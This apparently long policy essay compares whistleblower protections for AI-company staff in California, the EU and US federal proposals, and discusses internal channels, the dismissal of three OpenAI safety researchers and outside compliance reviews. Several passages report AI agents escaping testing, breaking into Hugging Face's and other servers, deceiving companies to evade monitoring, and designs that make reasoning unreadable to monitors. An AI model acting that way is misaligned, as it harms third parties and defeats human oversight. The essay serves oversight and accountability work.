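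This rule matters because employers usually give another reason for a dismissal. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised child-safety concerns. OpenAI said it dismissed her for discriminating against a male employee, which she denies, and outsiders can't tell who is right. SB 53 would make such a dispute easier for an employee to win, but only if her report qualified. Objecting to a product on child-safety grounds probably wouldn't count as reporting a catastrophic risk, so she would need to have reported a violation of some law.

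The penalty for retaliation is small. The state can fine a company up to $10,000 for each violation, while Ruth would lose $800,000 in unvested shares if the company dismissed her. She could claim damages, but it is unclear under SB 53 whether these include lost shares, so she might spend years arguing over that. The law's only reference to equity excludes a fall in its value from property damage.

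An early draft of the law covered contractors, board members and officers as well as employees, but legislators narrowed the protections between 2 and 5 September 2025. A California Assembly analysis lists the removal of contractors among the changes. Companies often hire contractors to attack models in search of weaknesses, so removing them left out some of the people most likely to find a danger. The analysis also lists a cut in the maximum civil penalty for breaking the law's other rules, from $10 million to $1 million.

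Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, an advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, defended the narrowing. He told the San Francisco Public Press that protecting too many people might lead to more unfair use of the protection, and that companies had legitimate worries about trade secrets. The trade secret worry seems overstated, because SB 53 protects reports to officials rather than to newspapers, and exempts covered employees' reports from California's public records law.

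SB 53 lets a covered employee report a danger that hasn't yet hurt anyone, so the newspaper also goes a little too far in presenting the law as giving no protection before harm occurs. The difficulty is judging whether the danger is large enough to qualify. On a literal reading, the catastrophic-risk provision doesn't cover a report from an employee who expects a model to kill 49 people. New York's general whistleblower law has no such threshold, and covers a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety even if it threatens only one person.

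### The European Union

Since 2 August 2026, the EU's 2019 whistleblower directive has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act. It covers employees, former staff, job applicants, contractors and shareholders. It also protects colleagues and relatives who might face retaliation for a report, which matters in an industry where couples often work at the same few companies.

A whistleblower needs reasonable grounds to believe the information is true, and can go to an authority without first telling the company. She can go public if she has told the authorities and they haven't taken appropriate action within three months (six in some cases), or if she reasonably believes there is an imminent or obvious danger to the public. This right to go public comes closest to the fourth demand in the "Right to Warn" letter. If her employer then punishes her, courts presume the punishment was retaliation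 unless the employer proves otherwise.

The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, opened an encrypted channel for anonymous reports in November 2025. Anyone can send a tip, but legal protection comes from the national laws that implement the EU whistleblower directive. An engineer in San Francisco with a California contract would probably struggle to claim that protection.

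The EU rules are also narrower than SB 53 in that they cover acts that are unlawful or that defeat the purpose of the rules, but have no separate category for a danger that breaks no rule. Ruth could report an alarming but lawful model to California's attorney general with legal protection, while a colleague in Paris would first have to work out which provision of the AI Act the company had breached.

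### Federal proposals in the United States

No federal whistleblower law is written specifically for AI employees. The main proposal is the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (S.1792), which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in 2025 with bipartisan support. It would protect current and former employees and contractors who report a violation of federal law involving AI, a security weakness, or a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. It would cover reports to Congress, a regulator, the US attorney general or a supervisor.

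An employee who won her case could get her job back and receive twice her lost pay, plus compensation for other losses. If she earned $300,000 a year and the case took two years, the back pay alone would be $1.2 million. But courts haven't settled whether such laws cover unvested equity, according to *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali et al., 2026), so she could still lose much of her pay.

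Gitau and colleagues support the bill but object to its wording about a company's failure to "appropriately respond". An engineer might warn that a model can break out of its test environment, and the company might add one more password and declare the problem solved. If she then went to a regulator and the company fired her, the bill's wording would require her to show both that the danger was real and that the extra password was an inadequate response. The federal law for government employees uses almost the same standard of danger but doesn't require them to show that the response was inadequate.

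The bill also leaves out violations of state law, although California and New York have written most of the American rules that a frontier developer could break. It doesn't clearly cover people who work for third-party evaluators, either. An evaluator who finds that a company misreported her results to a regulator may be neither the company's employee nor its contractor.

Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections in June 2026 as an amendment to the annual defence bill. By mid-October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the bill (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). Congress was still working on the bill in early December. A broader bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act, also contains whistleblower protections.

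Congress could also weaken employees' existing protections. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House draft that would override state AI laws for three years. If Congress suspended SB 53's requirement that companies follow their published safety frameworks without creating a similar federal duty, a company that ignored its framework might break no law, and its staff would have no violation to report.

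For now, financial law may protect some employees. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act covers employees of publicly traded companies who report fraud against shareholders. Anthropic has been publicly traded since November 2026. If a listed AI company falsely told investors that it followed its safety framework, an employee who reported this might be protected because the statement misled investors, regardless of what it meant for public safety.

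### Four cases

Four invented cases show how much these rules differ.

**A concealed incident.** During ordinary use, a company's AI agent breaks into another firm's server and copies passwords. Managers stop it and tell nobody.

**A false statement.** A company's safety report says that outside evaluators tested the released model, but they tested only a much weaker version.

**A broken framework.** The company skips an evaluation that its published framework requires, as Ruth's colleague says hers did.

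To build faster, the chief executive lawfully cuts the time between finishing a model and releasing it from eight weeks to four. The company still runs every test it has promised.

The table shows whether each regime would protect an employee who reported the matter to an appropriate authority. It assumes a large developer and an employee whom the regime covers.

| | California's SB 53 | EU directive and AI Act | Federal bill S.1792 (not law) |
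|---|---|---|---|
| Concealed incident | Yes, if the company had to report it or safety staff see a catastrophic danger | Yes, if the AI Act required a report | Yes, if it broke federal law or the company mishandled a specific danger |
| False statement | Yes | Probably, if it breached a duty under the AI Act | Only if it broke federal law or involved a mishandled danger |
| Broken framework | Yes | Probably, if it also breached the duty to assess and reduce risk | Only if it broke federal law or involved a mishandled danger |
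| Decision to build faster | No, unless safety staff can identify a specific catastrophic danger | No | No, unless there is a specific danger that the company mishandled |

The company may not have had to report the concealed incident. SB 53 requires companies to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, but a loss of control counts only if it kills or injures someone. A company must also report an agent that deceives it to get around its monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. An agent that only broke into the server might fit neither description. The employee could then be reporting something that the company was legally free to conceal, and would need to argue that it pointed to a catastrophic danger.

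SB 53 covers the false statement and the broken framework best, because it makes the company legally accountable for what it says. The company has a defence if a false statement was reasonable and made in good faith, but the employee doesn't have to rule this out before reporting. She needs only reasonable cause to believe there was a violation.

The law leaves out disagreements over strategy, and the decision to build faster is mostly such a disagreement. If Ruth tells the attorney general that the race is reckless because the rival is no more dangerous than her own company, none of these regimes protects her. But SB 53 might protect her if she can report a specific danger that the lost four weeks would create. For example, a test of whether a model helps with biological weapons might take six weeks to do properly, and the last model might have failed it in week five. Ruth could then report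 that the company is about to release a model without finding out whether it has the same fault.

The law could go further and protect any employee who sincerely believes that a strategy is reckless. The best argument for this, made in the "Right to Warn" letter, is that the most serious risks may arise from conduct that no legislature has yet banned. But almost anyone who lost an argument about strategy could then claim protection, and courts would have to decide which strategies were reckless. Officials might also be unable to act on the employee's report. LawAI notes that California's attorney general has no clear mandate to step in when a company has broken no law, even if a protected whistleblower has described a catastrophic danger.

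An employee who objects to her company's public strategy is usually expressing an opinion rather than disclosing anything secret. Banning contracts that stop her from criticising the company would help her more than giving her another way to report to the attorney general.

### Who exposes wrongdoing and what happens to them

In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), the economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales examined 216 reported cases of fraud at large American companies between 1996 and 2004 and identified who first exposed each one. Employees did so in 17% of cases, compared with 13% for the media, 10% for auditors and 7% for the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal agency that polices such fraud. Of the employees the researchers could name, 82% said they had been fired, had quit under pressure or had seen their responsibilities change significantly.

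The study covers only frauds that somebody discovered, so it can't show how many employees kept quiet. Fraud also has a legal definition and often leaves a trail in the accounts. An employee who thinks a model is too dangerous to release may have nothing as clear to show.

Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, looked more closely at individual whistleblowers. They drew 30 cases at random from public lists of notable whistleblowers, covering 1978 to 2020 and 15 industries, and recorded 58 details of each from interviews, news reports and academic work. They gave ranges where the record was unclear:

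| | Share of the 30 cases |
|---|---|
| Worked for the organisation responsible | at least 90% |
| Had a moral motive | at least 87% |
| Had a financial motive | 27% |
| Sought anonymity | 13% |
| Suffered retaliation | 57–67% |
| Suffered harm to their careers | 43–57% |
| Gained in their careers | 17–30% |

Half of them first reported the problem inside the organisation, but by their final report at least 83% had gone outside it. Other research has found the same pattern, which fits people who try to fix a problem internally and give up.

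The retaliation figure is harder to apply to Ruth. The lists contain famous whistleblowers who succeeded in exposing something, and being fired helps make a case famous. Someone whose manager thanked her and fixed the problem would probably never appear on the lists. Beri and Baker acknowledge the bias and the small sample. Their cases are good evidence that fear of retaliation is reasonable, but not that a typical internal report has a 60% chance of leading to retaliation.

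### Rewards, anonymity and bad reports

The SEC pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties that result from their information. Beri and Baker recommend a similar scheme for AI, perhaps with a higher percentage because AI staff may give up very lucrative careers.

Dyck, Morse and Zingales found some evidence that such rewards work. In health care, where employees can often claim a share of money recovered for the government, employees exposed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in other industries, though health care differs in other ways too. The researchers found no sign that the stronger incentive had produced more frivolous lawsuits.

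A reward set as a percentage of the penalty is only useful if the penalty is large. SB 53's maximum is $1 million per violation, so a 30% reward would be at most $300,000, much less than the $800,000 in shares that Ruth could lose. The AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover. For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the maximum fine is €1.5 billion, and a 10% reward would be €150 million. The EU directive offers no rewards, but if the EU introduced them at 10%, an employee might be tempted to wait for a small problem to become an expensive one before reporting it.

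Rewards also attract useless tips. The SEC received about 24,980 tips in its 2024 financial year and paid awards to 47 people, roughly one for every 530 tips. Cases take years, so most of the 47 had probably reported in earlier years. Critics say that only 30 to 50 staff sort the tips. With 40 staff, each would have to sort more than 600 a year.

Useless tips waste time, but Beri and Baker argue that false reports do more damage if they lead to punishment. Let *p* be the chance that the government fines a company that breaks a rule, *f* the chance that it wrongly fines a company that obeys, and *F* the size of the fine. Obeying saves the company money only if

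(p − f) × F > the cost of obeying.

Suppose obeying a rule costs a company $10 million, the fine for breaking it is $50 million, and the government catches 40% of violations. If the government wrongly fines 5% of companies that obey, then obeying reduces a company's expected fines by $17.5 million, which is more than it costs. If it wrongly fines 25% of them, obeying reduces expected fines by only $7.5 million, so a company that cares only about money will break the rule. A whistleblower office can therefore tolerate many bad tips as long as it has enough competent staff to reject them.

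The same formula suggests that SB 53's penalties may be too small to deter violations. A company that would save $10 million by skipping a test has little financial reason to run it when the fine is at most $1 million, even if a whistleblower is certain to report the violation.

Letting employees report anonymously costs the government less than paying them rewards, and it makes retaliation harder. It also makes reports harder to check, because an investigator can't judge whether an unknown person was in a position to see what they describe. A channel that lets investigators send questions back to that person partly solves this.

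But anonymity may not last long inside an AI company. If six people can see the logs of a secret project and one has already complained to a manager, the company can easily guess who reported it. Two of the four people in Beri and Baker's sample who sought anonymity later lost it. Ruth should assume that her report could identify her and that she may need the law's protection against retaliation as well as anonymity.

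Trivial reports are more of a worry for the companies than for the public. If Ruth's colleague were wrong about the evaluation, the company would lose some time finding the log, but could end the matter by producing it.

### The companies' own channels

SB 53 requires a large developer to have a reasonable internal process through which covered employees can report catastrophic dangers and violations anonymously. The developer must give whoever files a report monthly updates on the investigation. It must also share the reports and responses with its officers and directors every quarter, though it needn't share them with anyone accused in a report.

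With monthly updates, Ruth would know after a month or two whether anyone was looking for the log. The quarterly reports prevent a middle manager from quietly burying a complaint. But the law doesn't define "reasonable". Company lawyers, whose duty is to the company, could run the channel. The law also doesn't explicitly forbid the company from trying to identify the person who reported.

The right to use the channel is also broader than the right to protection. Ruth can use the channel if she believes in good faith that there is a danger, but to win a retaliation case under SB 53, she needs reasonable cause for that belief. If she relied only on her colleague's story, she might use the channel properly, lose her anonymity and then lose her case. She would be safer if she first asked the colleague what they had seen and wrote down the answer.

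Companies set up their own reporting channels before the law required them. OpenAI published a policy on raising concerns in October 2024, a few months after the dispute over its exit agreements. The policy included an anonymous hotline and confirmed that staff could go to regulators. In its safety framework of the same month, Anthropic promised a way to report suspected breaches anonymously to the executive responsible for the framework, with a route to the board. It also promised not to use non-disparagement terms in a way that could discourage people from raising safety concerns publicly.

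OpenAI's policy covered a wider range of misconduct, while Anthropic's promise dealt more directly with the framework and with public criticism. When the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, graded seven AI companies in July 2025, it found that only OpenAI had published its full whistleblowing policy. The Institute treated publication as basic good practice and criticised the other companies, including Anthropic and Google DeepMind, for not meeting that standard. It also noted that OpenAI had published its policy only after the press exposed the company's exit agreements.

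Publishing a company's reporting policy lets employees and outsiders check who receives a report and whether that person could be its subject. It doesn't show whether reports lead to anything, because a company could have an excellent policy and investigate nobody. Reviewers could learn more if companies also published how many safety reports they received, how many they confirmed and how long each investigation took. California's attorney general must start publishing anonymised information about covered employees' reports in 2027, which should give a first indication of how often staff take their concerns to the state.

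A company can also accept reports about more than the law requires. Ruth could submit her objection to building faster through the same channel as her question about the missing evaluation, and the board might choose to answer both, though SB 53 requires the company to give her monthly updates only on the evaluation.

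## How internal dissent and outside oversight depend on each other

Suppose Ruth asks California's attorney general about the missing evaluation. She knows which test to ask about but can't open the log. The attorney general's lawyers can demand the log, but they had no reason to look for it before she asked.

There are at least three accounts of how employees who object relate to bodies outside the company:

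- Dissent **substitutes** for oversight. Regulators can't see inside, so objecting staff are the only check there is.
- Dissent **guides** oversight. Staff tell evaluators and regulators where to look.
- Dissent **excuses** the absence of oversight. A company tells legislators that it doesn't need inspectors because its own staff would object to anything reckless.

### Dissent as a substitute

Months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, two employees warned executives that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives answered that testing had to be quick to keep the releases on schedule. This account comes from The Next Web's *Twenty House Democrats press OpenAI over fired safety researchers* (2026), which describes a letter that members of Congress based on New York Times reporting.

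If the account is right, staff noticed a serious weakness when no regulator was in a position to. That supports the idea that staff can watch for problems in a regulator's place. But they couldn't order anyone to fix the monitoring, and the breach happened anyway.

Staff don't always tell the public what they see. OpenAI's agents hijacked a German wiki site, and the company reportedly knew about this for months. The public found out only when independent researchers revealed it, according to *OpenAI’s safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026). The employees who knew may have thought someone else would disclose it, or that they weren't allowed to disclose it themselves.

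### "Our staff would object"

Employees' silence should reassure an outsider only to the extent that employees would notice a problem and object where the outsider can hear. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 20% chance that a company has skipped a required test. If it has, there is a 60% chance some employee noticed, and a 50% chance that an employee who noticed would object in public. The outsider would then hear no objection 70% of the time when a company had skipped the test. Assuming nobody objects by mistake, silence should lower the outsider's suspicion only from 20% to about 15%.

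If employees are frightened, and the chance that one who noticed a problem would object falls to 10%, silence lowers the suspicion only to 19%. Outsiders then have almost no reason to trust the company just because its staff are quiet.

A company's claim that its staff are a good check on it can do harm, because legislators who are impressed by its conscientious researchers may feel less need for a law. A company that believes the claim could invite an outsider to count the staff's objections and find out what happened to each one.

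A more promising idea is that staff guide oversight. For a few weeks in the summer of 2026, an OpenAI employee had the job of doing this.

### Three researchers at OpenAI

After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research in for six days to investigate. Nolan notes that critics thought this was too little time and access. METR's technical contact at OpenAI was Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher who had worked at Anthropic. He had co-written OpenAI's safety strategy and studied how well people can monitor a model by reading its reasoning.

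Mikita Balesni also worked on the investigation. Before joining OpenAI, Balesni was a founding member of Apollo Research, another third-party evaluator, and was among the first to notice that models were becoming aware of being tested. At OpenAI, Balesni worked on alignment evaluations and on getting several companies to commit to keeping their models' reasoning readable.

Jasmine Wang had led a team at the UK's AI Security Institute. At OpenAI she co-led work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. She coined the term "pacing", which the July letter on slowing automated AI development popularized. By the three researchers' count, 394 OpenAI employees signed that letter.

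OpenAI dismissed all three around the end of September. The Wall Street Journal reported the dismissals on 1 October, and a week later the researchers published a four-page letter to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, Safety Advisory Group and Mission Advisory Council.

### What each side says happened

Korbak says OpenAI told him orally, not in writing, that he was losing his job because of how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote, as quoted in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026). In their letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni say that the investigation had no precedent, that OpenAI was still writing its policies during it, and that Korbak made every effort to follow the policies as they then stood.

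Wang says OpenAI's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. According to the letter, she had been given access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it, but the department didn't. The executive's messages appeared in her inbox among her own. She opened a sensitive one by accident and told the executive within minutes.

Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. According to the letter, Balesni coordinated with board members and senior executives when working with other companies, and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. The researchers deny being the source of a September article in The Information about supposed new model designs that would be harder to monitor, and say the article damaged their own work. They also deny telling the press about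 their dismissals.

OpenAI's version is much shorter. It said a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to a statement quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct involving multiple violations, and didn't link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident. It also denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out.

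According to reports later in October, OpenAI had checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, who was then at Redwood Research. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) says the researchers were suspected of leaking model designs. They say they never shared OpenAI's confidential information with anyone outside the company.

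### Why outsiders can't settle it

OpenAI hasn't published what information it thinks the researchers shared, who received it, which rules this broke or when those rules took effect. Nolan cites a Bloomberg report that at least some of the information was about the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure, but this could be anything from a rough description to a detailed design.

Much of what both sides say could be true. Korbak may have told METR something he thought the investigation required, while OpenAI's lawyers thought a rule clearly forbade sharing it. If so, the dispute is partly about whether the policies were as clear as OpenAI says or as unfinished as the researchers say. A dated copy of the policy, along with the messages and any approvals from managers, would help a lot to answer that question.

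The use of disappearing messages is weak evidence that the researchers leaked designs, because a careful researcher discussing a security breach would also want to use them. If the messages are gone, their contents can't show whether the researchers did it. Redwood, Greenblatt's employer, was one of the two organisations that OpenAI had let in, so some contact with it may have been authorised, but that wouldn't show that these particular chats were.

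METR presumably knows what Korbak told it, but it may not know what OpenAI had permitted him to say. METR also depends on OpenAI for future access.

The dismissals don't prove that OpenAI punishes dissent. Employers often have legal reasons not to discuss dismissals, so the company's silence doesn't show that the researchers did something terrible either. The three people may also have been dismissed for different reasons, since opening an executive's email has no obvious connection to how someone talks to an evaluator.

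Nolan quotes Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, who pointed out that Californian law protects reports to the government or inside the company, but not disclosures to private third parties. Bullock thought the law probably shouldn't protect such disclosures, though he withheld judgement on whether OpenAI had acted acceptably. His caution is reasonable, because anyone can call themselves a safety organisation. But a narrower law could protect staff who answer questions from an evaluator the company has invited in, within the agreed scope of the evaluator's investigation.

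### The feared chilling effect

The researchers worried most about their former colleagues. They wrote that "everyone at OpenAI is left guessing where the line is" if conduct that was normal one month becomes grounds for dismissal the next. Wang warned staff more strongly in a post that anyone who raises concerns or works closely with outside safety groups could be next.

This fear is plausible, but there is little direct evidence of how many employees share it. The three have an obvious interest in how people see their dismissal, and they may remember the old culture too fondly. They say OpenAI has had an open culture since its inception, but Daniel Kokotajlo, who left in 2024, told Fortune (2024) that there was already a "chilling effect" on staff trying to publish research on the risks of very advanced AI. He also thought OpenAI's communications and lobbying staff had a growing say in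 what researchers could publish.

Even if OpenAI had excellent reasons for the dismissals, employees who don't know those reasons can't tell whether it is safe to answer METR's next question, and some will say less. OpenAI could reduce that fear by publishing its rule for talking to evaluators, even if it never published the evidence against the three people it dismissed.

The researchers asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations, and to keep models' reasoning readable enough to monitor. They also asked it to honour a promise its chief executive, Sam Altman, made on 12 September to give independent evaluators ongoing access like that of employees. They feared that the company would instead use their dismissal as a reason to limit METR.

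On 29 October, twenty House Democrats led by Greg Casar of Texas sent Altman 11 sets of questions and asked for answers by 13 November. They asked what the researchers had shared, why that was a reason to dismiss them, and whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising concerns or talking to safety groups. They also complained that OpenAI's August reply to an earlier letter from Casar hadn't mentioned the two employees who warned about monitoring. Such a letter can embarrass a company, but it doesn't legally require an answer, as a subpoena would.

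The Democrats also asked OpenAI to continue its pause on training, testing and tool use for its most capable models until independent oversight was in place. The same day, OpenAI announced that its new monitoring systems had flagged the Hugging Face breach more than 30 hours ahead in a replay. That is encouraging, but people who build a monitor after an incident know what it needs to catch. An outside evaluator could test the system on incidents its designers haven't seen and count its false alarms. The evaluator would probably learn more by also asking the staff who gave the original warnings what still worries them.

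### What reviewers learn from staff

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) is the best general treatment of how outside reviews use staff. In a compliance review, an independent organisation checks whether a company follows its own safety framework, not whether the framework is any good. Such a review could settle Ruth's question about the missing evaluation but not her doubts about racing.

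Homewood and colleagues divide a reviewer's sources into four kinds. They would do very different amounts of good in Ruth's case:

| Source | Examples | Would it reveal the missing evaluation? |
|---|---|---|
| Structural | Published policies, organisation charts | No. They show only that the company promised to run it |
| Procedural | Internal reports, system documentation | Perhaps not, if the reports repeat the false statement |
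| Operational | Interviews with staff | Yes, if someone who knows speaks |
| Technical | Monitoring systems, code, logs | Yes, if the reviewer knows which log to open |

The most basic review that Homewood and colleagues describe uses only structural sources, and the company then announces that a review took place. Ruth's company would probably pass such a review. The more ambitious version adds procedural documents and staff interviews every 12 months.

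Suppose that a framework requires 200 tests, the company skipped one, and a reviewer has time to check 20. Choosing at random, the reviewer has a 10% chance of finding the gap. Let *s* be the chance that an employee who knows about it tells the reviewer. The reviewer's chance of finding it is then

s + (1 − s) × 0.1.

If *s* is 50%, the chance is 55%. If fear reduces *s* to 10%, the chance falls to 19%. Doubling the reviewer's time, so that the reviewer checks 40 tests, would then raise it only to 28%, so candid staff help more here than a second team of reviewers would. But the employee's tip is useless if nobody has the right to open the log.

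Reviews can help dissenting staff too. Homewood and colleagues suggest giving employees a lightly redacted version of the report under a confidentiality agreement. Ruth could then learn whether another team had run the evaluation without opening that team's files. She might find that her colleague was wrong, and drop a complaint that could have seriously harmed her.

The choice of reviewer affects what staff will say and what the reviewer will understand. The large accounting firms are experienced in compliance reviews but know little about frontier AI. Evaluators such as METR understand frontier AI but have little experience with compliance reviews. Law firms are good at interviewing people, and attorney-client privilege may protect what staff tell them, but the privilege would usually belong to the company, which could use it to keep the findings secret. Homewood and colleagues favour combinations,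 such as an accounting firm working with an evaluator. All of these firms may be too lenient with a client they want to keep.

### Why staff hold back

Homewood and colleagues identify several reasons why employees self-censor, withholding or altering what they tell a reviewer. Employees may fear retaliation from managers or coworkers, believe that speaking up won't change anything, want to protect their pay, or worry that their confidentiality agreements forbid them to talk.

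Shared rewards can make this worse. Homewood and colleagues cite an experiment in which people acted dishonestly as a group when rewarded collectively, and suggest that releasing a model or raising a company's market value could have a similar effect. Since Anthropic went public, an employee who tells a reviewer about a serious failure may lower the value of their colleagues' shares.

The company may not want candour either. If a review records that staff knew about a danger and nobody responded, someone later harmed could use the record to show negligence. A lawyer could therefore advise staff, in good faith, to be brief with reviewers, and many of them would be less candid as a result.

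When employees censor themselves, the reviewer gets less information, and that information is biased because it comes mostly from employees who have nothing to report. The staff survey had the same problem, since critics were less likely to answer it.

### Surveys, interviews and clear rules

Anonymous surveys reach many people with little effort, but they work badly in small teams, where a manager may recognise who wrote an answer. The reviewer should therefore keep the raw answers confidential and publish only totals for large groups.

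A technique called randomised response, which the statistician Stanley Warner introduced in 1965, gives people more protection. In one version, each employee privately tosses a coin before answering whether they have seen the company skip a required test. On heads they answer truthfully, and on tails they answer "yes" whatever the truth is. No "yes" incriminates anyone. But if 1,000 people reply and 56% say yes, about half of them said it because of the coin, so the estimated share who have really seen a skipped test is

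2 × 0.56 − 1 = 12%.

The coin adds a lot of noise. With 1,000 replies, the estimate could easily be off by 6 percentage points either way, and a team of 30 would be far too small. The reviewer can learn from the result whether there is something worth asking about in person, but not which test is missing.

Private interviews can reveal the missing test if staff believe they are private. The reviewer should choose whom to interview, and interview enough people that being on the list doesn't identify anyone as the source. If the reviewer asks for a log after speaking only to Ruth, the company will guess at once who mentioned it, but it will find that hard if the reviewer has spoken to 40 people.

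Some of the security measures that Homewood and colleagues recommend elsewhere make this harder. They suggest recording which files a reviewer reads, and note that company lawyers may need to monitor access to sensitive material. Both are sensible precautions against leaks. But if a reviewer opens one obscure log the morning after an interview, anyone monitoring access can more or less identify the source. Asking for all 200 logs at the start would hide what the reviewer is looking for, but it would also give them more sensitive material than the job requires.

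Clear rules would have helped most in Korbak's case. Homewood and colleagues recommend that management explain exactly what confidentiality agreements cover and what it expects staff to tell reviewers. A one-page rule could allow staff to tell an admitted reviewer anything relevant to the safety framework, apart from a short list of exceptions such as passwords and the model's parameters. Staff who were unsure would ask a named person, who would reply in writing within a day. Changes to the rule would apply only to later conversations.

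A rule like that also protects the company, which could show exactly how an employee had broken it. The rule won't help an employee who expects her manager to punish her less openly, so companies need the surveys and interviews too.

Homewood and colleagues also mention bonuses for compliance and penalties for failures. These could easily backfire, because a team that would lose its bonus if a reviewer found a skipped test has one more reason to keep quiet about it. Rewarding people for reporting failures, including their own, would be safer.

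### What outside bodies add

Even fearless staff couldn't compare companies as METR did when it worked inside four of them. Such comparisons are useful to companies as well as to the public debate, because companies rely on beliefs about each other. Homewood and colleagues note that Meta and OpenAI define acceptable risk partly by what their competitors have already released. If each company believes the others are careless, all of them may relax their standards. An independent review of a rival could correct that belief.

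METR had its six days because OpenAI invited it, but some outside bodies can compel a company to hand over documents. California's attorney general issued an investigative subpoena to OpenAI at about the time of the dismissals, as part of a broader inquiry into cybersecurity incidents and AI risks. The Federal Trade Commission also opened an investigation into safety practices at Anthropic and OpenAI. Neither inquiry is known to cover the dismissals, but investigators in both can demand records that an employee would risk her job by copying.

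Governments can also impose the same rules on rival companies. Suppose Ruth and her colleagues persuade their company to delay a model by three months. Its rival gains three months, and the company's leaders will remember that the next time someone asks for a delay. If a regulator imposes the same delay on both companies, the gap between them stays the same.

Employees can start this process. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thezvi reports that both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the July letter. Balesni was trying to arrange shared commitments on keeping models' reasoning readable. But if a company breaks such a commitment because a rival seems about to break it, staff at other companies can only complain.

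### The White House accord and the EU's powers

Two arrangements that came into effect in 2026 might provide some of what staff can't. On 3 December, the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, December 2026). The deadline implements the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, voluntary commitments that President Trump and the companies signed in September.

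Since 2 August, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. The Commission can demand documents and information from the companies. If these aren't enough, it can evaluate a model itself, ask for access to the source code and appoint independent experts to help. It can also restrict a model's sale in the EU.

| | Auditors under the White House accord | European Commission under the AI Act |
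|---|---|---|
| Compare companies | Only if auditors use the same standards and share results | Yes |
| Compel documents | No, the company's contract with the auditor decides | Yes, with fines for refusal |
| Bind rivals together | Six companies, voluntarily | Every company that supplies such models in the EU |
| Speak to staff in private | Depends on the contract | No express right |

The accord's main weakness is that companies must hire auditors by the end of December, but the minimum standards for the companies' internal controls aren't due until 31 January 2027. The first auditors may therefore sign contracts before anyone has settled what they should check. Because companies choose and pay their auditors, a company that wants an easy audit can look for an auditor who won't insist on interviewing staff privately. The January standards could still fix this by requiring private interviews,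 and the first contracts could allow their terms to change.

The EU's powers are much stronger, but they concern documents and models. The AI Act's articles on general-purpose models contain no express power to interview employees. Legislators could have copied one from the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, which lets the Commission interview anyone who consents. When the Commission sends a written question to an AI company, the company's lawyers will usually answer it. Employees can still send tips through the AI Office's reporting channel, and a good tip would help the Commission request the right document.

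The Commission's powers also may not cover the incidents that worried people most. Bloomberg reported on 4 December, according to Reuters, that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies' agents had escaped during testing, and some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption covers such tests. If they are right, the EU could inspect a finished product closely but would have much less say over how the company tested it.

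### Confidentiality and trust

Companies have a serious objection to this. They can't work if staff pass designs to whichever outsiders they trust, or if nobody dares to speak frankly in meetings. OpenAI said it couldn't do its work without a high degree of trust. Companies have reason to worry. In October police arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device in an executive meeting room, though the engineer has pleaded not guilty.

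Outside reviewers can also be a security risk. Homewood and colleagues cite a count of 247 security incidents that third parties caused at public companies between 2000 and 2020. At about 12 a year across thousands of companies, such incidents seem uncommon, but a stolen frontier model could do more damage than most stolen data. Banks and cloud companies face similar risks and still let private firms check their security. AI companies could protect themselves as they do, by vetting reviewers, keeping the most sensitive documents in a supervised room and limiting what any one person can see.

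The objection justifies rules about who learns what, but not keeping safety failures from everyone outside the company, because a reviewer can usually report a failure, such as Ruth's missing evaluation, without revealing any secret behind it.

Model designs are a harder case because the trade secret may itself be the danger, as when a new design makes a model's reasoning impossible to read. Perhaps the company could keep the design secret but tell an evaluator how much of the model's misbehaviour its monitors now miss. If the monitors caught 90% of planted misbehaviour in the old model but 50% in the new one, the evaluator could raise the alarm without knowing how the new model works. But to rule out a badly chosen test, someone outside the company would eventually need to see more than these figures, and the company would have to trust that person.

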